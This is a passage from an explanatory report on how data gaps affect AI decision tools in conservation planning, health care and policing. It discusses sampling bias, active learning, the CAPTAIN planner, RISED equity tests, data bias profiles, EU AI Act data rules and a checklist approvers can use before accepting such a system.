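Volunteers choose their own sites, so organizers can only encourage them to go elsewhere. Savery and Luca cite research in which "behavioural nudges" led volunteers to survey recommended places. *The second Southern African Bird Atlas Project* reports that the atlas shows contributors maps of survey effort so they can see which areas need visits. Leaderboards usually count species or submissions, which encourages people to return to rich, well-known sites. *Optimizing future biodiversity sampling by citizen scientists* proposes ranking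 people by how useful their observations are instead.

Some areas will still get too few visits. In *Adaptive sampling for ecological monitoring using biased data*, Pescott, Powney and Boyd (2025) divide the study area into strata and use these to guide further sampling. They found that the method's success depends on whether the strata capture the link between where people go and what they are measuring.

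Suppose half of a region is upland, and heather grows in 60% of upland squares and 10% of lowland ones. If volunteers visit 10 upland and 90 lowland squares, they will find heather in about 15% of them, although the true share is 35%. Giving the upland and lowland results equal weight corrects the estimate to 35%, and more upland visits make it more precise. Dividing the region instead into eastern and western halves with the same mix of upland and lowland would leave the estimate at 15%.

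### Recorders and cameras

Camera traps and sound recorders can work for months in places that volunteers rarely reach. They produce far more recordings than experts can label, so projects train a model on a labeled sample. In active learning, the model's output determines which recordings an expert labels next.

McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, reviewed 164 studies and found good evidence that active learning reduces the number of labels needed for training. But it deliberately selects unusual recordings, which give a misleading estimate of the model's accuracy. Suppose a model correctly identifies 98% of ordinary recordings and 60% of difficult ones, and 5% of all recordings are difficult. Its true accuracy is about 96%, but an expert who checked only the difficult recordings would put it at 60%. McEwen and colleagues therefore advise reserving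 some of the experts' time for labels used only to test the model. A survey that sends people to uncertain sites likewise needs some random visits to check the resulting map.

New equipment does not automatically correct taxonomic bias. Real deployments of active learning were rare and mostly involved birds, whales and dolphins, while bats, insects, amphibians and fish got little attention. The review found no deployment that redirected its fieldwork based on what it had already recorded, and *Adaptive sampling in ecology* (2024) describes the approach as little used.

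### Monitoring quality in CAPTAIN

Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, introduced CAPTAIN, the reinforcement-learning planner described earlier, and used it to compare three kinds of monitoring. In each of 250 simulations, the program chose areas to protect while human disturbance and climate change altered where species lived. The table compares the results with protecting areas at random:

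| Monitoring | Additional species saved | Simulations in which it beat random protection |
|---|---|---|
| Full counts at every step | 26% | 97.2% |
| Presence or absence at every step, with errors typical of volunteers | 24.9% | 97.2% |
| Full counts once, at the start | 20% | 91.2% |

Repeated surveys with errors did better than a single perfect one, because the single survey went out of date. The result supports regular volunteer recording in places that are changing quickly. It matters less for an old forest where the same trees stand for decades.

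The experiment does not show which of the three kinds of monitoring is the best value, because the team gave them all the same cost. It also provides little evidence about uneven coverage, because the simulated volunteers reported on every cell at every step, whereas real volunteers leave most cells empty. CAPTAIN performed well despite errors scattered across a complete map, but that is much easier than working from a map with half the country missing.

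CAPTAIN also reduced species losses relative to Marxan, by an average of 9.2% with one initial survey and all the land chosen at once. The advantage grew to 18.5% when both programs protected one area at a time and CAPTAIN used repeated full surveys. Because the timing and the monitoring changed together, the comparison does not isolate the effect of better data.

Later work has mainly extended what CAPTAIN optimizes. *Future-proofing agrobiodiversity* applied CAPTAIN to 186 wild relatives of European crops. Accounting for climate-driven range shifts and the variety of environments each species occupies left 64% fewer species unprotected than planning from current ranges alone. *Using artificial intelligence to optimize ecological restoration for climate and biodiversity* found that giving biodiversity even a low or moderate weight led to the selection of sites that were much better for threatened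 species but captured less carbon. Neither result shows how much a planner should spend on surveys.

### National data programs

Some countries have filled their maps remarkably fast. Hughes, Demirel and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the adequacy and representativeness of species distribution data*, measured the share of 5 km cells with at least one GBIF record:

| Area | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
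| South Korea | 26% | Almost 100% |
| Japan | 44% | 95% |
| New Zealand | 60% | 99% |
| Tropical South and Southeast Asia | 13% | 47% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 19% | 37% |
| All land | 12% | 25% |

The team attributes part of the growth in Japan and South Korea to national institutes that digitized existing data. This is often the cheapest way to fill a gap because nobody has to return to the field. Phone users have also added new sightings, and *Boosting biodiversity monitoring using smartphone-driven, rapidly accumulating community-sourced data* combines these with other sources to study where species live across Japan.

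However, one record per cell is a low standard. Worldwide, 28% of the cells with data have a single record, and 51% have five or fewer. The figures also count records rather than decisions, so they do not show that either country now protects better land.

Coverage has grown little in North Africa and Central Asia. Libya still has records from less than 5% of its area, and coverage in Turkmenistan and Afghanistan has barely increased. Even a large number of records can be misleading, because much of Afghanistan's total comes from one set of 169,604 samples of bacteria, fungi and other microbes, and those samples have no usable coordinates. Hughes and colleagues point to political and language barriers, and to governments that keep data in closed databases.

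The European Union and Japan's environment ministry pay for GBIF programs that mobilize data in sub-Saharan Africa, the Caribbean, the Pacific and Asia. But the rules of the Global Environment Facility, a major international fund, don't allow countries to spend its money on monitoring.

Japan and South Korea are wealthy and already had large collections, so their success is weak evidence of what the same spending would achieve in Libya. Benin is a more useful example for poorer countries. A separate plant database covers half of Benin's area, and Hughes and colleagues credit national census projects for that coverage.

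Mexico began much earlier, creating its national biodiversity commission, CONABIO, in 1992. The commission has paid for surveys and gathered data on Mexican specimens held in foreign museums. This shows that a middle-income country can sustain such a program for decades.

### Random tests and wider recruitment in health care

A hospital can learn about patients whom doctors never test by inviting a random sample of them to be tested. Suppose 1,000 patients have never had a diabetes test. The hospital tests 100 at random and finds five cases, which suggests about 50 among the thousand, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 113. Even the low end, 1.6%, is above the 1.5% risk at which screening becomes worthwhile, so the hospital can start screening the rest without a larger study. If many invited patients decline, though, the sample is no longer random.

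Research programs can also recruit people whom earlier studies missed. The American program All of Us, for instance, aims to enroll at least a million people and gives priority to under-represented groups. Enrolling 900 people from a group instead of 100 cuts random error to a third, but it does not correct for self-selection. If the healthier members of a group are more willing to join, estimates of illness will be too low however many enroll. Programs can reduce this problem by paying participants for their travel and time, or by taking measurements near their homes.

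Health economists can put a monetary value on new data by pricing each year of healthy life that better decisions would save. *Quantifying the potential value of entomological data collection for programmatic decision-making* does this for surveys of the mosquitoes that carry malaria. It compares the estimated value with what the US President's Malaria Initiative spent per person at risk on mosquito monitoring from 2021 to 2023. A hospital could compare the value and cost of a testing program in the same way.

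### Local surveys and random patrols

A police department can pay for a local victimization survey, but reliable figures take many interviews because most people have not been victims of a recent crime. In Usaquén and Kennedy, the Bogotá districts discussed earlier, 500 interviews each would reach about 90 victims in Usaquén and 65 in Kennedy. The two districts' reporting rates differ by 15 percentage points, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 13 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 3,300 interviews in each district. The department should decide beforehand how large a difference would change its patrols, and pay only for the interviews needed to detect a difference of that size.

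Random patrols show what officers would find in places the software never selects, but they can prevent fewer crimes. If a patrol prevents an average of 0.3 crimes at a predicted hot spot and 0.1 elsewhere, moving 10 of 100 patrols from hot spots to random squares reduces the number of prevented crimes from 30 to 28. Random patrols can also expose residents to stops that nothing in the records justified. If crimes are missing from the records because victims did not report them, a survey can measure them without sending any officers.

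### The cost of waiting

Habitat can disappear while surveyors work. In the two-region example, if both regions lose more than 9% of their value during the survey, the planner would do better to buy A immediately, even if the survey would be perfectly accurate. Bennett and colleagues cite threatened species that people kept monitoring until the species went extinct.

Helmstedt, Holden and colleagues (2025), in *How monitoring matters for nature conservation*, report that formal studies have rarely found that monitoring produces better outcomes than spending the same money directly on management. Yet some institutions spend nearly half their budgets on monitoring. For decision-focused monitoring, the researchers advise stopping once more data are unlikely to change the decision.

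Planners can often act and learn at the same time. They can buy the land that ranks high under every plausible assumption and survey only the places whose ranking is uncertain, or they can act everywhere and adjust the plan as results come in. Adjusting later works poorly when the first action is irreversible, such as allowing a mine.

The case against monitoring also relies on counting only some of its benefits. Helmstedt and colleagues list 15 reasons to monitor, many of them unrelated to choosing between known options. Bird surveys that have run across North America since 1966 and Europe since 1980 revealed declines that changed national policy. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot estimate the value of discovering an unknown threat. The same records can also inform many later decisions, which a calculation for one reserve leaves out. But one could claim such benefits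 for almost any survey, so Helmstedt and colleagues ask organizations to explain in advance how the data would lead to better outcomes.

### Being watched, and control over the data

Collecting new data can burden people in ways that a survey's budget doesn't show. Patients may get false alarms from extra tests, crime victims have to recall what happened to them, and camera traps set for leopards also photograph people gathering firewood. Data collectors can reduce these burdens by asking for consent, deleting images of people and keeping records no longer than they need them. If no result could change a decision, the new data has no value for that decision, and collecting it would burden people without any prospect of a benefit from it.

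The data can lead to restrictions on farming or hunting for communities on land that planners want to protect. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues note in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback* that governments created some early reserves by forcing people out. They propose adding local people's views to CAPTAIN's objective. Residents would compare alternative plans, mark places such as hunting grounds or sacred sites, and respond again after the program revised its plan.

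The proposal has to deal with disagreement within communities, where the most vocal or best-connected people can dominate. Suppose one plan scores 9 for one group and 1 for another, while a second plan scores 4 for both. Averaging favors the first plan, 5 to 4. Silvestro and colleagues would instead maximize the score of the worst-off group, which favors the second. They also suggest testing the software on language models playing residents, to spare real people repeated requests, but insist that this can never replace consultation. Nobody has yet tried the full system with a real community.

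A community can have a say in the plan without controlling the data. A map of sacred sites or rare plants can attract looters and collectors, so a community may reasonably refuse to share one, or refuse a survey. If the planner then leaves the cells for that area blank, the optimizer will treat them as having little value, and the community may lose conservation funding it would have welcomed. The planner can respect the refusal by marking the cells as withheld, entering a range of plausible values, and asking the community whether it wants protection and on what terms.

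## Setting conditions for use

The person who approves a decision-support system, such as a hospital director, a police chief or the head of a parks agency, usually did not build it. That person can still decide in advance what evidence a supplier must provide and which findings would lead to refusal. Two recent tools provide tests that could be included in these conditions, and the law requires some of the same evidence.

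### Comparing scores with need

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests for medical AI systems before hospitals use them. To pass, a system has to give stable answers when staff record the same facts differently, rank patients about equally well in every group, select mostly the same patients when the cut-off moves, run fast enough, and give consistent explanations. A further test, Equity, checks whether the scores follow patients' needs.

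The Equity test compares each patient's score with a separate measure of need, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the two put patients in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, and RISED sets the minimum at 0.70. The test also compares each group's average score with its average need, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and allows a difference of up to 0.10. A group with an average need of 0.40 and an average score of 0.25 would exceed that limit, with a difference of 0.15.

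A valid measure of need cannot be the training label or anything that went into the label. It must come from outside the data the model uses, and a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use. The paper's examples include nurses' urgency ratings and deaths after discharge. Medical cost, the label in the care-management case, would not qualify.

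The team calculated the correlation on seven sets of records, once with the label and once with another measure:

| Records | Correlation with the label | Correlation with another measure | The other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | 0.73 | 0.60 | Index of chronic illnesses |
| Heart disease patients, 1989 | 0.63 | −0.38 | Cholesterol |
| Hospital patients with diabetes, 1999–2008 | 0.15 | 0.76 | Earlier hospital stays |
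| National survey, heart disease, 2024 | 0.31 | 0.51 | Self-rated health |
| National survey, diabetes, 2023 | 0.37 | 0.72 | Self-rated health |
| Examination survey, diabetes, 2021–2023 | 0.54 | 0.83 | HbA1c blood test |
| Telephone survey, heart disease, 2024 | 0.38 | 0.41 | Days of poor physical health |

The same scores for hospital patients with diabetes would fail badly by one measure and pass by the other, but the pass means little because the model already used earlier hospital stays as an input. The figure for cholesterol was negative because older patients more often take cholesterol-lowering drugs.

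A low correlation can therefore mean that either the scores or the measure is wrong. This is why RISED treats a failure as a reason to find a better measure and leaves the Equity result out of the pass-or-fail decision. That is sensible for a first failure, but a supplier could blame the measure indefinitely. The approver should therefore set a deadline for obtaining a valid measure, and refuse the system if its scores still fail.

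None of the seven comparisons used a measure that met all three conditions, so they show why the choice of measure matters but not how well the test works with a good one. A test on emergency records with triage ratings has been prepared, but it has been run only on a small demonstration sample.

The bar of 0.70 also does not suit every measure. If a share p of patients have a need that is simply present or absent, and no two patients have the same score, the highest possible correlation is

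√(3p(1 − p)).

A model reaches the highest possible correlation when it ranks every patient in need above everyone else. If 5% of patients die after discharge, a perfect ranking has a correlation of only 0.38. With a yes-or-no measure, a correlation of 0.70 is possible only if between about 21% and 79% of patients have the need. In the examination survey, 13% of people had diabetes, which puts the maximum at about 0.58, so the correlation of 0.54 with the label was close to the maximum. An approver should ask for the highest possible value alongside the result.

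RISED's other tests need similar care. The cut-off test, for example, varies the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.90 and fails a system if any value changes the decision for more than 10% of patients. On the synthetic patients, the largest change was 19.9%, but moving the cut-off by five percentage points changed only about 2% of decisions. A hospital should test the range of cut-offs it might use.

It should also ask how many people the test left out. The telephone survey had 457,670 respondents, but the team kept only the 44,888 who answered every question it used. Some answers were missing because states choose which optional questions to ask.

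### Data bias profiles

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, added faults to data on purpose to see which did most harm. They removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They also varied how easily a model could work out a person's group from the other inputs. (The paper calls such inputs proxies, but they stand in for group membership and not for the goal of the system.)

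The team used seven datasets, repeated each experiment ten times and left the test data unchanged. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models correctly identified positive cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. The last column gives the AUC of a model that predicts the group from the other inputs.

| Prediction and groups compared | No added fault | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed | AUC for predicting the group |
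|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 93% |
| Income, married and unmarried | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 99% |
| Reoffending, White and Black | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 69% |
| Local crime rate, White and other | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 98% |
| Employment, White and other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 68% |
| Credit risk, over 25 and younger | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 79% |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | almost 100% |
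| Skin images, light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 89% |

Label bias mattered most. Changing all the positive labels widened the gap by at least 18 points in six of the eight comparisons. Removing the whole group clearly widened the gap only for women in the income and X-ray data, and removing 80% of the women from the income data left the gap at 9 points.

Label bias had a worse effect when the inputs revealed group membership, because a model can score one group lower only if it can distinguish its members. In the employment data, where the groups were hard to tell apart, wrong labels made the model miss more positive cases in both groups. The gap between them stayed small even though the model got worse, so an approver should ask for each group's results as well as the gap.

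In six of the eight comparisons with a fifth of the labels changed, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap than including it. But in five of those six, the difference was smaller than its standard deviation across runs. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, well-labeled records from disadvantaged groups for testing.

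These findings apply to groups whose outcomes a model can partly learn from other people's records. Geographic gaps can still do harm in conservation, where an optimizer may give an unvisited valley no value. Under-representation could also matter more for a disease whose symptoms differ between groups.

A "data bias profile" combines three measurements. The first is the difference between the groups' shares of the data, and the second is how well the other inputs predict group membership. The third, a test for label bias, is whether a model separates positive from negative cases less well for the disadvantaged group. A developer can calculate all three without outside data.

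The profile has no thresholds for acceptable bias, and a good result does not prove that a label is unbiased. The check for label bias works when wrong labels make a group's outcomes harder to predict. But if a group consistently receives less care, its recorded outcomes may be just as predictable as those of other groups. In the care-management case, the program predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so this check might not have detected any bias.

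### The EU's rules on data

The EU's AI Act sets data requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers listed uses such as access to essential services. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text, as amended in July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, have to:

- state what the data are supposed to measure and represent
- identify gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them
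- examine possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs
- use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors
- account for the place and setting where people will use the system

If a system is not trained, as with a scoring formula that experts wrote by hand, these duties cover only the data used to test it.

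These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the first date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The deadline for certain systems that public authorities use is 2 August 2030, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

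The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the problem to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. A hospital that buys a system in December 2026 therefore cannot rely on Article 10, but it can write that article's duties into its contract.

The amending law also removes an obstacle to auditing. Measuring coverage by ethnicity or health status requires sensitive personal data, which EU law restricts. Until now the Act let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias. The amending law extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may process the data only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

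### What a representativeness rule misses

A dataset can match the population's makeup and still record some people's needs poorly. Suppose 80% of a city's residents belong to group A and 20% to group B, and a hospital's dataset of 10,000 patients has the same proportions. In each group, 10% of people have diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed 90% of the cases in A and only half of those in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
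|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Patients with diabetes | 800 | 200 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 720 | 100 |
| Recorded rate | 9% | 5% |

The dataset is representative, but a model trained on it will learn that group B is healthier. Adding 6,000 more patients from B would make the groups equal in size, but B's recorded rate would stay at 5%. Testing the blood of 500 randomly chosen patients from B would reveal the underdiagnosis, because about 50 would have diabetes and only about 25 of those would already have a diagnosis.

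The duty to state what the data are supposed to measure addresses the problem more directly. If a provider writes that diagnoses represent illness, an approver can ask for evidence that they do so equally well in both groups. But Article 10 does not prescribe a test of that assumption, or a degradation test to show whether the gaps change any decisions.

### US rules on patient-care tools

According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, a 2024 federal rule on health software (HTI-1) requires decision-support tools to show clinicians their inputs, logic and performance by group. Another 2024 rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bars federally funded health providers and insurers from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools." These providers and insurers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce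 the risk of discrimination from those tools.

A search for such inputs would have missed the care-management program because it did not use race, though the general ban on discrimination could still apply. Neither rule sets a minimum level of data coverage. Federal agencies can revise both rules, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on them.

### Limits on predicting crime

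The AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of the person's traits, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Authorities could enforce them from that August, but the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action when it wrote *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, about a year after the ban took effect.

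The ban covers predictions about people, so its wording does not appear to cover software that ranks map squares by recorded burglaries. In the Bogotá simulation, this kind of system moved patrols away from districts with low reporting rates. A police department in the EU therefore cannot assume that a lawful system has adequate data.

In the United States, restrictions have come mainly from cities. Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, banned predictive policing in 2020. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol the same year but cited its cost, so their decision is not evidence about the quality of the system's data.

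### Conservation planning

No comparable rule applies to conservation planning. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include choosing land to protect, and Ammar and colleagues describe the spread of AI through applied ecology as "largely ungated." They propose that agencies and a system's future users agree on performance thresholds in advance. Developers would report results separately by species group, habitat and region, and warn users when they apply a model outside its tested conditions.

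The British Bat Survey already follows some of this advice. Volunteers put out sound recorders, software identifies the species, and experts check the results, particularly for bats that are rare or hard to identify. The checks find errors in the recordings, but they don't detect bats in places without recorders.

The main international agreement, the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework of 2022, does not fill the gap. Under it, countries aim to protect 30% of land and sea by 2030 and report on their progress. But according to Pollock and colleagues, nearly all of its targets and indicators lack essential information, so countries often have neither a baseline nor a way to measure change. Most sightings do not show how abundant a species is, and information on how species interact is often missing, especially in the ocean. Scientists have named only about 2 million of an estimated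 8.7 million species of animals, plants, fungi and other complex organisms.

A country can therefore do well on an indicator while losing species that the indicator does not cover. The protected area can reach 30% without including the places where unrecorded insects live. The framework's Red List Index tracks extinction risk only in groups that assessors have fully covered at least twice, which has long meant birds, mammals, amphibians, corals and cycads. An agency that wants a standard for data coverage has to set its own.

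### An acceptance list

The following conditions can apply in any of the three fields:

| Condition | Evidence that would satisfy it | Finding that should stop use |
|---|---|---|
| The objective matches the goal | A written goal and label, with need compared across groups at the same score | One group has clearly greater need at the same score, and the supplier will not change the label |
| Coverage is known | Records and observation effort for each place and group, including cases left out of testing | Nobody can say how well the records cover the people or species affected |
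| Results hold on independent data | Tests against complete species lists, blood tests of a random sample or a victimization survey | The system chooses worse than the current method does |
| Gaps do little harm | A degradation test that copies the real gaps | The loss exceeds the agreed limit, and no correction brings it back within that limit |
| Decisions do not control the evidence | The source of each record, logs of visits that found nothing, and some randomly chosen checks | The system's own decisions produce most new records, and nobody collects others |
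| Someone can detect failure and act | A review date, figures to watch and a named person who can switch the system off | Nobody has both the information and the authority to stop it |

The approver should set the numerical limits before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever figure the supplier achieved. For example, a parks agency might decide that a plan made from thinned data may lose at most 2% of the species that the full-data plan protects. Limits should be stricter where a mistake would do more harm, such as when a decision is hard to reverse.

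Some results will be inconclusive, often because a test included too few people from a small group. The organization can then run the system for a few months without acting on its output, and compare its choices with those of staff. Missing evidence should count against the system at this stage, since the supplier is better placed than patients or residents to provide it.

Rejecting a new system can also do harm, because the current method may have the same gaps. Suppose a hospital's doctors now find 50% of the patients in group A who need extra care and 30% of those in group B, while a new system would find 60% and 25%. If A is the larger group, the system would help more patients overall but leave B worse off. The hospital could use the system for its main list and reserve some places for patients from B whom doctors refer, then check whether the share found in B is at least 30%.

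An approver can also accept a system for only part of its intended use. A planner might use it to rank land for birds and well-surveyed plants, and leave decisions about fungi to specialists until there are enough fungal records to test the system.
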